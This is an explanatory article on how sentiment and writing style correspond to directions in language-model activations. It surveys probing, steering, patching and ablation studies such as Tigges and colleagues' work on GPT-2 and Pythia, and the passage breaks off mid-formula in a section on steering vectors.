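# Style vectors and sentiment directions in language models

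## What it means for a style to be a direction inside a model

A language model continues text by turning it into long lists of numbers, transforming those lists many times, and computing a probability for every word that could come next. Researchers have found that some properties of text, such as the gender of a noun or the favourable tone of a review, correspond to fixed directions among these numbers. When a property has such a direction, a weighted sum of the numbers measures it, and adding a vector to the numbers while the model writes can change the property in the output. A style vector is a vector of this kind computed from labelled examples of a style. A sentiment direction runs from negative to positive text.

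### From text to activations

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. LLaMA-2, a 2023 Meta model used in many of the founding experiments, has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer computes something from a token's vector and the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds the result to the token's vector rather than replacing it. The running sum is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is the activation, written a below. Adding a vector to the stream halfway up the stack is therefore the same kind of operation that a layer performs.

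*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) describes how a model's last step turns its final activation vector a into word probabilities. The model has an output vector u for every word in its vocabulary, and a word's probability is proportional to exp(a · u), where a · u is the dot product, found by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are therefore a · (u_queen − u_king), which depends only on a's position along the direction u_queen − u_king. This holds by construction at the last step, but the model's design guarantees nothing comparable for earlier layers.

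### Directions, with numbers

Suppose activations have only two coordinates, and two favourable reviews give (5, 2) and (3, 4), while two unfavourable ones give (2, −2) and (0, 0). The averages are (4, 3) and (1, −1). Subtracting the second from the first gives the difference of means, v = (3, 4), which is the simplest way to compute a direction. Dividing v by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length 1 that points the same way.

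A fifth review has the activation (2, 1). Its dot product with the direction is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. The dot products for the favourable reviews are 4.6 and 5.0, and those for the unfavourable ones are −0.4 and 0. The average of these four is 2.3, so the fifth review is slightly on the unfavourable side. Steering replaces the activation a with a + λv, where λ is the steering strength. With λ = 0.5, the fifth review's activation moves to (3.5, 3) and its dot product rises to 4.5, close to those of the favourable reviews.

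Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so it compares their directions regardless of length. It is 1 for (3, 4) and (6, 8), 0.96 for (3, 4) and (4, 3), and 0 for (3, 4) and (4, −3), which are at a right angle. In a space of thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to a right angle. In 2,048 dimensions, the size used in *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a typical random cosine is about 0.02. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) measured values between 0.005 and 0.024 when they compared a random direction with several sentiment directions. A cosine of 0.3 is therefore far more overlap than random directions would show, even though the angle looks wide.

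Park and colleagues pointed out that the cosine between two directions can change even when the model's predictions don't. Multiplying the first coordinate of every word's output vector by three and dividing the first coordinate of every final activation by three leaves every dot product, and therefore every prediction, unchanged. But the output directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at a right angle, become (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine of 0.8. Training constrains only the predictions, so it does not determine which version is the real geometry. Park and colleagues proposed a rescaled dot product under which concepts that can vary independently, such as language and gender, are at right angles. Later work somewhat weakened the case for this proposal by showing that random vectors can also be nearly at right angles under such a rescaling.

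### The linear representation hypothesis

The general claim that models encode properties as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces its current form to a 2022 sentence by Elhage and colleagues: "Neural networks represent input features as directions in activation space." The hypothesis builds on an older observation. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues reported that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". How well such analogies hold depends on the test. GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one collection but under 30% in a larger one.

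Elhage's sentence can mean that all features are directions or that some are. The first reading is false because transformers arrange some features, such as the days of the week, in a circle, which no single direction can capture. Many examples support the second reading, but no counterexample could refute it, since it doesn't claim to cover every feature. Lee and colleagues therefore want every such claim to name the model, the layer, the feature and the dataset. The definition of the feature alone can determine whether researchers find a direction. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear classifiers distinguished black pieces from white with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's with 99% accuracy. A search for a style direction may likewise fail only because the labels divide the texts in the wrong way.

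*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of claims that differ in which representations they count as the same. For example, the stretched and unstretched vectors above count as the same under a claim about predictions but as different under a claim about angles.

Park and colleagues separated three meanings of "linear representation": that the differences between matched pairs (king and queen, man and woman) all lie along one line, that a linear classifier can measure the concept, and that adding a vector can change it. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the three are linked at the model's last layer. They then tested this on LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts and found a common direction for all but one, the relation of a thing to its part. In one example, the model's most likely next word after "Long live the" was "king". Adding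 a small amount of the male-to-female direction made "Queen" the most likely, and adding four times as much moved "king" out of the top five. In a related test, adding this direction made "queen" more likely relative to "king" but did not affect the choice between "King" and "king".

This evidence is unusually clean, but it concerns single words at the final layer, while tone and style run through whole passages. Experiments on sentiment and similar properties tend to work best in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues note that existing theory gives no guarantee for those layers, and it is an open question why the measurements look most linear there.

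### Reading a direction, adding it, and finding out whether the model uses it

Calling a style a direction in a model can mean that a weighted sum of the activation's components predicts the style, that adding a vector to the activation changes the style of the output, or that the model relies on the direction when it processes or produces the style. These claims call for different tests. The table applies each test to the fifth review, whose activation was (2, 1).

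| Test | What the experimenter does | Activation afterwards | What success supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Fits a simple classifier, usually logistic regression, to predict a label from activations | (2, 1), unchanged | The property is readable |
| Steering | Adds a multiple of a vector while the model writes | (3.5, 3) | Adding the vector changes the output |
| Directional patching | Swaps in the value along the direction from another text, here the review that reads 4.6 | (3.56, 3.08) | The output follows the direction over values that occur in real text |
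| Directional ablation | Sets the value along the direction to its average, 2.3 | (2.18, 1.24) | The model needs the direction for the task |

Ablation requires choosing a baseline. Setting the value to zero would have placed the review among the unfavourable ones, whose values are about zero. The formula in *Steering the Language Axis* avoids this by measuring from the average activation.

A probe can detect style along a direction that the model does not use to produce its output. Suppose formal text gives the activation (1, 1), informal text gives (−1, −1), and the later layers use only the first coordinate. A probe on the second coordinate classifies every text correctly, but deleting that coordinate or adding to it does not change the output.

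Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, produced something close to this in networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks only on pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so that tense could not help with any decision, and then fitted a probe to tell past from present. For one type of network the probe reached 82.8%, against 82.9% when the training data had mixed tenses; guessing gives 50%. Much of the information came from pretrained word vectors. When networks started with random vectors instead, the probe reached only about 60 to 63%, even with the ordinary training data. The networks were older and smaller than today's models, and the probe was a small neural network rather than a linear one, but the same reasoning applies to today's models. A property can be present in the activations because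 the input words carry it, whether or not the task needs it.

Another reason for caution is that the direction that best detects a style may not be the best one for steering a model toward it. Suppose formality raises the first coordinate by 1 and leaves the second alone, while text length moves both coordinates up or down together. The best linear classifier subtracts most of the second coordinate from the first to cancel the effect of length. If the two coordinates vary equally and correlate at 0.9 within each class, its weights are proportional to (1, −0.9). These weights work well for classification, but adding them to the activations as a vector would also shift the second coordinate, which formality doesn't affect. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) gives the general relation. The ideal classifier weights are w = Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Δμ is the difference of means and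 Σ is the covariance within the classes. Multiplying w by the covariance of the activations gives a multiple of Δμ, so either direction can be computed from the other if the covariances are known.

How much this matters in practice seems to vary by model. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) identified the directions in which a change most affects later computation, at the same token and the next seven, and restricted probes to those directions. This improved steering with the probes by a median of 118% for Gemma models, 57% for Qwen, 23% for Mistral and 17% for Llama, and the probes still detected the concepts nearly as well. Ordinary probes evidently pick up a good deal that predicts the label but has little effect on the output. However, *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that, across several model families, steering works better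 when two classes are more clearly separated in activation space. That evidence is a correlation for one steering method, but it gives some reason to expect that a well-separated style can also be steered.

An intervention can produce the expected output without using the mechanism that normally produces it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates this with a network of three hidden units. The first and third copy the input, the second is always zero, and the output is the third unit plus twice the second. An input of 1 gives the activation (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1, while an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5) and an output of 5. If an experimenter patches the first run with the second run's value along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, the activation becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third unit, which normally determines the output, would give the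 same result, but this patch works by changing the second unit, which stays at zero for every real input. In a network this small, the distinction depends partly on the choice of axes, since a rotation turns the patched direction into the third unit's direction.

The symptom is clearer in a language model. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that patching one such direction in a model's MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, lowered the measured preference for the right answer by 46.7%, whereas patching the entire MLP gave −8%. A part should not have that much more effect than the whole. The original study considered patches in the residual stream less prone to the illusion, which is somewhat reassuring because style vectors are usually added there.

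Steering needs controls too, because any large enough intervention will change what a model writes. One control is to add random vectors of the same length. Another is to measure how much each intervention shifts the model's predictions on neutral sentences, and to compare directions only when those shifts are equal. The work of Tigges and colleagues is the usual starting point for the subject because they used probes, steering, patching and ablation to study sentiment in two families of small models, GPT-2 and Pythia.

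### An early precedent: the sentiment neuron

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, to predict the next byte of about 82 million Amazon product reviews, without any labels for tone. The network's state consisted of 4,096 numbers, or units. One unit tracked sentiment so closely that a threshold on it alone sorted IMDB film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, while a classifier using all 4,096 reached 92.88%. When the researchers held the unit at 1 or −1 while the network wrote, it produced favourable or unfavourable product reviews, though the unfavourable ones sometimes contained kind sentences. A single unit is a special case of a direction, with a one in one coordinate and zeros everywhere else. The sentiment directions that Tigges and colleagues later found in transformers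 spread over many coordinates.

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, examined the claim that this unit held nearly all of the network's information about sentiment. They removed it from a classifier's inputs and retrained the classifier. Accuracy on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of sentences from film reviews, went from 91.76% to 91.87%. The unit alone gave 88.52%, and 100 randomly chosen units usually did better than that. Sentiment could therefore be read from many other units too. This result shows where the information is, but because they didn't alter the network itself, it doesn't show whether the network's writing depended on the unit. The experiment of holding the unit fixed is better evidence on that question. It shows that the unit can change the tone, but not whether the network could have produced the same tone without it.

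Radford and colleagues also warned that what a network encodes depends on its training text. They trained theirs only on product reviews, and suspected that it was insensitive to qualities that matter in business reviews, such as hospitality and atmosphere.

### Sentiment, emotion and style

Sentiment is the favourable or unfavourable attitude a text expresses. Emotion is finer-grained. Many datasets use the psychologist Paul Ekman's six categories (anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise). Another tradition places emotions on scales of valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how activated or calm they are). Writing style in the narrow sense covers formality, word choice, sentence length and the habits by which readers recognise an author.

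Research on style vectors tends to group several qualities of text under "style". Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, define style as "how something is said rather than what is said", and list emotion, sentiment, politeness, formality and persona as examples. They compare style to a filter that changes the phrasing but keeps the facts. This comparison works well for formality, since "The meeting's off" and "We regret that the meeting will not take place" report the same fact.

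Comparing style to a filter works less well for sentiment. "Delicious" is praise, but it is also about food, and so are its opposites, "bland" and the literal sense of "disgusting", so the word has no neutral content for a filter to cover. Across the vocabulary, though, sentiment and subject can vary independently, with "delicious" and "bland" for meals and "reliable" and "faulty" for machines. Park and colleagues call such concepts causally separable. A sentiment direction free of food is therefore possible in principle, and whether a method finds it depends on what it compares. Subtracting "bland" from "delicious" cancels the food, while subtracting "faulty" from "delicious" keeps it. Park and colleagues similarly warn that if the French texts in a dataset were mostly about men, a probe for French could also pick up gender.

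Style is harder to separate from content when a model invents a story than when it rewrites a finished text. In a rewrite, the facts already exist, and the model can change how they are told. When a model is asked for a negative story about a holiday, there are no facts yet, and the obvious way to make the story negative is to include bad events, such as lost luggage, a week of rain or a quarrel between the couple. A writer could describe a perfect week in a sour voice, but few readers who asked for a negative holiday story would have that in mind. Diallo and colleagues cite research in which people infer fear from an event in a text, such as someone meeting a snake.

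For emotion and sentiment, then, a more workable way to separate style from content is by whether the target style requires the content, since the distinction between wording and facts doesn't work here. A description of a miserable holiday requires something to go wrong, but it doesn't require a restaurant. If a restaurant appears because the style vector came from restaurant reviews, it is a result of domain bias.

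## The sentiment direction: how it was found and what it does

Tigges and colleagues searched for a sentiment direction in OpenAI's GPT-2 models, released in 2019, and the research group EleutherAI's Pythia models, released in 2023. The models had between 85 million and 2.8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The researchers generated short film reviews from the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is". In each review, the adjective and verb were either both favourable ("incredible", "enjoyed") or both unfavourable ("horrible", "hated"). A model that follows the tone should continue a favourable review with a word like "great" and an unfavourable one with a word like "terrible". They used 55 adjectives to find the direction and kept another 30, along with the verbs, for testing.

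The template isolates tone better than natural reviews, which differ in many other ways. Its favourable and unfavourable versions share every word except the adjective and the verb, so subtracting one average from the other should largely cancel whatever the model encodes about films. But every example was about a film, so the template alone could not show whether the models use the same direction for other subjects.

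### Five ways to find the direction

Tigges and colleagues recorded the activation a at the adjective, one layer at a time, and computed a direction from these activations in five ways.

| Method | Direction | Information used |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | μ₊ − μ₋, the average activation for favourable adjectives minus the average for unfavourable ones | Labels |
| K-means | c₁ − c₀, the difference between the centres of two clusters | Activations only |
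| Principal component analysis (PCA) | The direction along which the activations vary most | Activations only |
| Logistic regression | w/‖w‖, where the probability of "favourable" is 1/(1 + exp(−w · a)) | Labels |
| Distributed alignment search | The direction θ for which patching changes the model's answer most | Labels and the model's output |

K-means sorts the activations into two groups so that each activation lies as close as possible to the average of its own group. On the four made-up reviews used earlier, it separates the two favourable ones from the two unfavourable ones, so it gives the same direction as the difference of means, (0.6, 0.8). PCA gives (0.55, 0.84), which has a cosine of 0.998 with that direction. Neither method shows which end of its direction is favourable, so the experimenter has to decide that afterwards.

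Distributed alignment search differs in that it runs the model. It takes a review with activation a and another of opposite sentiment with activation b, and applies the directional patching described earlier, replacing a with a + (b · θ − a · θ)θ. It then adjusts θ in small steps so that the patch moves the model's answer further towards the ending that suits the other review.

In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five directions were similar. The directions from logistic regression and the difference of means had a cosine of 0.991. The lowest cosine, between the directions from K-means and alignment search, was 0.726, far above that of any of the five with a random direction. Tigges and colleagues concluded that all five were noisy approximations of a single direction. That is plausible, but a cosine of 0.726 leaves room for differences, because only about half of each vector's squared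 length (0.726² ≈ 0.53) lies along the other.

The design of the dataset makes it less surprising that K-means and PCA found sentiment without labels. The reviews were identical up to the adjective, and the researchers had chosen the adjectives for their sentiment, so sentiment was bound to be among the largest differences between the activations.

### Reading sentiment in ordinary text

To see what the direction measures outside the template, Tigges and colleagues applied it to OpenWebText, a collection of web pages like those in GPT-2's training data. They computed the dot product of each token's first-layer activation with the K-means direction, divided the range of values into 20 equal intervals and sampled 20 tokens from each. GPT-4 was given a few words of context for each sampled token and labelled it positive, neutral or negative. The labels were mostly negative at one end of the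 range and mostly positive at the other, with a wide neutral stretch between them.

The researchers took the most extreme 0.1% of tokens at each end and checked how often the direction agreed with GPT-4. Agreement ranged from 78% for K-means to 89% for logistic regression. These figures cover only about 0.2% of tokens, so they are weak evidence of how well the direction ranks ordinary words. The researchers also made only a cursory check of GPT-4's labels. Still, web pages cover many subjects, and a direction that responded only to praise and criticism of films would not have agreed with GPT-4 this often.

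In the first layer, the activation mostly reflects the word itself. "Fail" is a negative word, but "You never fail" is a compliment, so a model has to revise its reading of the word in context to handle the sentence correctly. The researchers wrote 27 such examples and compared the value at the negated word in the first and tenth layers of GPT-2 small. The value changed sign in 78% of cases along the PCA direction, 89% along the difference of means and 100% along the logistic regression direction. These changes show that the direction measures more than a word's dictionary sentiment. The researchers also found individual neurons that seem to take part in the revision, though they acknowledged that this evidence is anecdotal. One neuron is active on "hesitate" when a negation precedes it, and another on "but" after "not bad".

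### Changing the model's answer

Tigges and colleagues then used directional patching to test whether the direction affects the model's output. They took favourable and unfavourable versions of the template reviews, with adjectives they had not used to find the direction, and swapped the value along the direction between the two versions. They measured the log-odds of favourable endings against unfavourable ones, and counted how often the swap reversed the model's preference.

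They repeated the test on phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film-review sentences. Pythia-1.4B had to answer "Positive" or "Negative" after each phrase. They dropped the 17% of phrases that the model misclassified and paired the rest by length, which gave 460 pairs. The table combines these results with those from the earlier tests on GPT-2 small.

| Direction | Agreement with GPT-4 on extreme tokens | Negated words that changed sign | Template answers reversed | Treebank answers reversed |
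|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment search | 86% | 96% | 100% | 53.5% |
| Logistic regression | 89% | 100% | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Difference of means | 80% | 89% | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| K-means | 78% | 96% | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| PCA | 81% | 78% | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random | not tested | not tested | 0.0% | 0.6% |

Every sentiment direction did far better than a random one, so the effect is real. But on natural phrases, four of the five methods reversed fewer than 20% of the answers. Counting reversals misses swaps that weaken a preference without overturning it. A finer measure is how far the swap moves the log-odds, where 0% is no effect and 100% reaches the value for the other phrase. By this measure, the difference of means scored 27.5% on the Treebank and 73.9% on the template, and alignment search scored 47.0% and 109.8%.

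The design of the test may explain part of this drop. The two versions of a template review have their emotional words in the same positions, but two Treebank phrases match only in length. Swapping values token by token can therefore move a strong adjective's value onto a word like "the", where later layers may use it less. On the other hand, all the figures are a little optimistic because the table shows the best result from any layer.

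The method that best detects a property is not always the best at controlling it, as the logistic regression row shows. Logistic regression did best on both reading tests, but on the Treebank it reversed slightly fewer answers than the difference of means and about a third as many as alignment search.

Alignment search was the only method that optimised its direction for the model's output. It may have done best because it found the part of the sentiment difference that later layers use, or because it found a direction that changes the answer by a route the model doesn't normally take, as in the three-unit network described earlier. Tigges and colleagues acknowledged the second possibility and the related risk of overfitting, and kept the simpler methods as a check.

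The Treebank result counts against the crudest form of overfitting, since a direction that fit only the template's wording would not have transferred best. There are signs of milder overfitting, however. When the researchers let the search use two directions at once, the share of Treebank answers reversed fell from 53.5% to 49.0%, and with three it fell to 39.4%, although both versions still reversed 95.5% of the template answers. The added directions evidently fit details of the template. The Treebank test also cannot rule out that the direction changes the answer by a route the model does not normally use, because such a route might work for any film review.

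Directions found on the template transferred best to the Treebank in the middle layers. This suggests that sentiment is not merely a property of the input words, since the first layer would then be expected to do best. *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern for probes fitted to Meta's LLaMA models. Information about whether a text is positive or negative was most concentrated in the middle layers, where probes were up to 14% more accurate than prompting the model for the answer.

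Tigges and colleagues also tried steering, though on a much smaller scale. They gave GPT-2 small the start of an enthusiastic film review and subtracted increasing multiples of the direction in the first layer while it wrote the rest. The completions gradually became more negative, reaching extremely negative at a strength of −17, but stayed more or less coherent. The test used a single prompt, and the researchers put more trust in patching, which uses only values from real text.

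### How sentiment collects at commas, full stops and names

A model that has to finish "This movie is" needs information from words much earlier in the review. Attention heads, the components of a layer that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, do this work. The simplest arrangement would be for heads at the last token to read the adjective and the verb directly. Tigges and colleagues found such heads in GPT-2 small, but they also found an indirect route. Nine heads carried out most of the task, in three steps:

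1. Some heads find the emotional words, which are the adjective and the verb.
2. They write sentiment information to the second occurrence of "movie", a word with no sentiment of its own.
3. Later heads read the adjective, the verb and "movie", and write the result to the last token, where the model predicts the next word.

Patching only the sentiment direction in these heads' output at the adjective and the verb reversed 58.3% of the answers, while patching their full output there reversed 97%. The direction therefore accounts for most of the heads' effect, but not all of it. The indirect route through "movie" was fairly minor in this short template, as patching the two main heads that write to that word changed the log-odds by only 7% and 4%.

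Tigges and colleagues called the collection of sentiment at neutral tokens the summarization motif. It was much stronger in a harder task, where one character loves parties and joins them, another hates parties and avoids them, and both receive an invitation to a gala. The text ends with "John feels very", and the model has to choose between "excited" and "nervous". Pythia-2.8B was the smallest model that could do this. Its attention heads read John's attitude mainly from the comma after "John hates parties" and copied it to the later "John" and to "feels". Other heads then read it from those two words.

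The researchers measured how much information passed through the commas by swapping activations between stories in which the characters' attitudes were reversed. They held each head's attention pattern (how much weight it gives each token) fixed and changed only the information it received from those tokens.

| Activations swapped | Change in the log-odds of the right answer |
|---|---|
| Whole phrases, including the commas | −75% |
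| Words before the commas, with the commas unchanged | −38% |
| Commas alone | −37% |

Two commas thus had as much influence as all the words before them. Fixing the attention patterns prevented the heads from reading from other tokens instead once the commas had changed. The figures therefore measure how much information normally flows through the commas, not whether the model could work without them.

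The reliance on punctuation grew as more text separated the characters' attitudes from the rest of the story. Tigges and colleagues put a full stop after each character's attitude and inserted irrelevant details, such as the colour of a hat, before the story continued. They divided the effect of patching the full stops by the effect of patching the phrases before them. The ratio was 0.29 with no inserted text, 0.63 with 10 tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22, so at the longest distance patching the full stops had a larger effect than patching the phrases. The researchers suggested that summaries may become more important as models handle longer texts. That is a reasonable guess, but they tested only one template and one model, over distances of a line or two.

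This pattern makes sense because the activation at "hates" cannot reflect the later word "parties". The comma comes after the whole phrase, so a later head can get the phrase's sentiment from that one position. An experimenter who records activations at only one token may therefore miss sentiment stored at others. Consistent with this, Di Palma and colleagues found that the last token of a text was not always the most informative one for sentiment in the LLaMA models.

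### How much of the task depends on the direction

To test how much the model relies on the direction, Tigges and colleagues used directional ablation on natural text. They selected Treebank sentences that contained at least one comma and that Pythia-2.8B classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the direction found by alignment search at every token and every layer reduced accuracy to 62%. Removing it only at commas reduced accuracy to 82%. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than 1%. This control was important because any disturbance could only lower accuracy from 100%.

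The study's abstract gives larger numbers for the same results because it reports each loss as a share of the model's accuracy above chance. Guessing would be right half the time, so the model had only 50 points of accuracy above chance to lose. The loss of 38 points is 76% of that, and the loss of 18 points is 36%. The abstract attributes nearly half of the total effect to the commas (18/38 = 47%).

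The commas' share of the effect is smaller when measured in log-odds. Removing the direction everywhere reduced the log-odds of the right answer by 71%, and removing it at commas reduced them by 18%, about a quarter as much. Accuracy changes only when an answer switches between positive and negative, so the two measures can differ. By either measure, the commas matter more than their lack of meaning would suggest, especially since the researchers had not selected sentences in which a comma follows an emotional phrase.

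In another version of the experiment, the researchers replaced each comma's entire activation with the average activation of all commas. Accuracy fell by 19 points and the log-odds by 17%, almost exactly as much as when they removed only the sentiment direction. So nearly all the information at the commas that helped with this task seems to lie along that direction. Across the whole sentence, though, some useful information must lie outside it, because accuracy was still 12 points above chance when they removed the direction from every token.

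### Beyond film reviews

The main weakness of this evidence is its narrow subject matter. The template was about films, the Treebank consists of film reviews, and the steering prompt was a film review. The Treebank's wording differs greatly from the template's, but the domain is almost the same. Film reviews were the only natural text on which Tigges and colleagues tested the direction's effect on the output.

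Most of the evidence on other subjects concerns reading sentiment. Besides the OpenWebText test, another experiment used the K-means direction from film adjectives to classify adverbs in a different template: "The traveller [adverb] walked to their destination. The traveller felt very". In GPT-2 small, accuracy was 50% before the first layer, rose to 84.2% after the sixth and fell to 31.6% at the end. GPT-2 medium reached 94.7% after its eleventh layer but fell to 65.8% one layer later. The direction can carry over to a new subject and a new class of words, though not reliably at every layer.

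The evidence for other languages comes from inspecting the direction's readings by eye. In the middle layers of Pythia-2.8B, the direction gave plausible readings for the opening of a Harry Potter novel in French. It did not do so in the earliest layers, probably because the model splits French words into unhelpful fragments.

In *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?*, Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2026) ran the widest test across domains, using three collections of text that people had rated for sentiment. The first contained fiction, poetry and hymns in English and Danish, some more than 200 years old. The second, EmoBank, contained letters, blogs, news, essays, fiction and travel guides, and the third contained Facebook posts. For each collection, they computed a difference of means by subtracting the average of clearly negative sentences from the average of clearly positive ones, then used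 the resulting direction to score all three collections.

Rank correlation measures how well the scores agree with the human ratings, and is 1 when both put the sentences in the same order. Directions applied to the collection they came from reached 0.66 to 0.70, and those applied to a different collection reached 0.64 to 0.67. The largest drop was 0.04, when the direction from Facebook posts was used to score EmoBank. Holding out part of each collection for testing hardly changed the within-collection figures, so the comparison is fair.

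This is good evidence that a sentiment direction can be portable, but it has two limits. First, Lyngbaek and colleagues used a sentence-embedding model, which turns a sentence into one vector and doesn't write text. Its developers trained it to give sentences with similar meanings similar vectors, which may make transfer easier than in a generative model. Second, the collections were varied, and EmoBank alone spans six kinds of writing. When the positive and negative texts both cover many subjects, the differences in subject tend to average out. A direction computed only from restaurant reviews would be more likely to reflect their subject as well as their sentiment.

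Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, studied two generative models, the versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. They computed directions for eight emotions from GoEmotions, a labelled collection of Reddit comments, and measured each text's activation along all eight. A classifier given only these eight numbers distinguished positive from negative tweets with 88.66% accuracy for the smaller model and 90.70% for the larger. The directions therefore transferred from Reddit comments to tweets, although the classifier was fitted to labelled tweets.

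Removing the emotion directions had a much smaller effect than these accuracies might suggest. The researchers compared it with removing random sets of directions, scaling the removals so that both changed the activations by the same amount. On tweets, removing the emotion directions lowered accuracy by 2.39 points more than the random removal in the smaller model and 1.10 points more in the larger. On film-review sentences, the extra losses were 0.66 and 0.57 points, neither statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

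These losses are much smaller than the 38 points in Pythia, but differences between the experiments would produce such a gap even if both models relied on sentiment equally. Tigges and colleagues completely removed a task-optimised direction from every layer. Khan and colleagues worked at a single layer with directions for emotions, and the matching limited them to small changes because a random set of seven dimensions holds less than 1% of an activation's squared length in models of this size. Later layers could also have recovered the information from elsewhere. The Qwen results are therefore weak evidence against the model using a sentiment direction.

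Khan and colleagues also tested whether classifiers fitted to tweets or film reviews would work on 20,000 Amazon product reviews without refitting. These classifiers combined the emotion measurements with Qwen's own log-odds for "positive" against "negative". They improved on Qwen's uncorrected answers but did not consistently beat classifiers that used the log-odds alone, so the emotion directions added little to the model's own answer in the new domain.

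A sentiment direction can also transfer between models of different sizes. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) fitted a sentiment probe to the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, and used 2,000 pairs of unlabelled activations to work out how the activations of a 410-million-parameter model correspond to the small model's. Without any sentiment labels for the larger model, the transferred probe reached an AUC of 0.875, compared with 0.885 for a probe fitted to that model directly. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive text above a random negative one. The texts were again sentences from film reviews, so the result does not show whether the probe would work on other subjects.

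### What a single direction leaves out

A single sentiment direction might be a simplification of two separate directions, one for praise and one for criticism. Tigges and colleagues argued that there is no definite answer to whether it is, because they had also found a direction x that separates emotional words from neutral ones. If y is the sentiment direction, then p = x + y points towards positive words and n = x − y towards negative ones. Starting from p and n instead, one can recover y as (p − n)/2 and x as (p + n)/2, so both pairs span the same plane.

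Suppose neutral words lie at (0, 0), positive ones at (1, 1) and negative ones at (−1, 1). Subtracting negative from positive gives (2, 0), a horizontal direction. Neutral words are halfway between the other two groups horizontally, but below the line joining them. Lyngbaek and colleagues found this kind of arrangement in their sentence vectors. The averages for negative, neutral and positive sentences formed a triangle, and the individual sentences followed a curve, the banana in their title. If generative models have the same geometry, moving a negative text's activation halfway towards positive would make it neither positive nor negative, but it would still differ from a neutral text's activation.

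In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) examined how much of the difference between a positive and a negative text a single direction captures. They had GPT-4o write 3,536 short texts about 221 events. It wrote about each event in four tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and for four audiences, including specialists and children, with a favourable and an unfavourable version each time. In one event, a restaurant changes a reservation time. In the unfavourable version, it explains the change badly and its guests have to wait. These pairs therefore differ in what happened as well as in how the text presents it, although Du and colleagues describe the event as fixed.

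In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they subtracted the activation of each unfavourable text from that of its favourable partner. Averaging these differences over 155 events gave a shared sentiment direction. The average difference over 33 new events had a cosine similarity of 0.953 to 0.975 with that direction. The direction therefore generalises well to new events in generative models larger than those Tigges and colleagues studied.

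For individual pairs, however, the shared direction accounted for only 17 to 30% of the squared length of a typical difference, or a cosine of about 0.41 to 0.55. Removing that direction left 83 to 91% of the original length. The figures are compatible because most event-specific material, such as the guests' wait, varies from pair to pair and cancels in the average. A vector computed from a few texts, or from many texts on one subject, would retain more of this material.

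After removing the shared direction, Du and colleagues could still identify a pair's tone and intended audience from what remained of its difference, with accuracy well above that for shuffled labels. The change from complaint to praise therefore differs somewhat between formal and casual writing. They measured this on stored activations, which doesn't establish that the models use the pattern.

To get closer to answering that question, they steered Llama towards a different tone with vectors from which they had removed the sentiment direction. GPT-4o judged the steered output closer to the target tone than the comparison text in 92.8% of cases, and 150 of 152 outputs kept the sentiment that the prompt had asked for. Claude Sonnet 5, judging the same texts, gave a figure of 93.6%. The vectors were averages over both favourable and unfavourable texts, so the experiment shows that tone can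 change while sentiment stays the same. Whether Llama uses the difference between formal and casual praise remains untested.

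## How style vectors are built from labelled text, and how well they classify it

Tigges and colleagues found their sentiment direction by comparing reviews that were identical except for an adjective and a verb. Few styles have such closely matched texts. Researchers usually have a corpus of labelled texts, such as reviews marked positive or negative, each by a different writer and on a different subject. They build a style vector by averaging over this kind of corpus. The method developed between 2022 and 2024, starting from work on single sentences.

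### One vector for one sentence

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, asked whether adding a vector to a model's activations could make it write a chosen sentence word for word. They used the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters, 12 layers and activations of 768 numbers, and left its parameters unchanged. For a sentence with tokens x₁ to x_T, they searched for the vector z that made the sentence most probable:

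ẑ = argmax_z Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, z)

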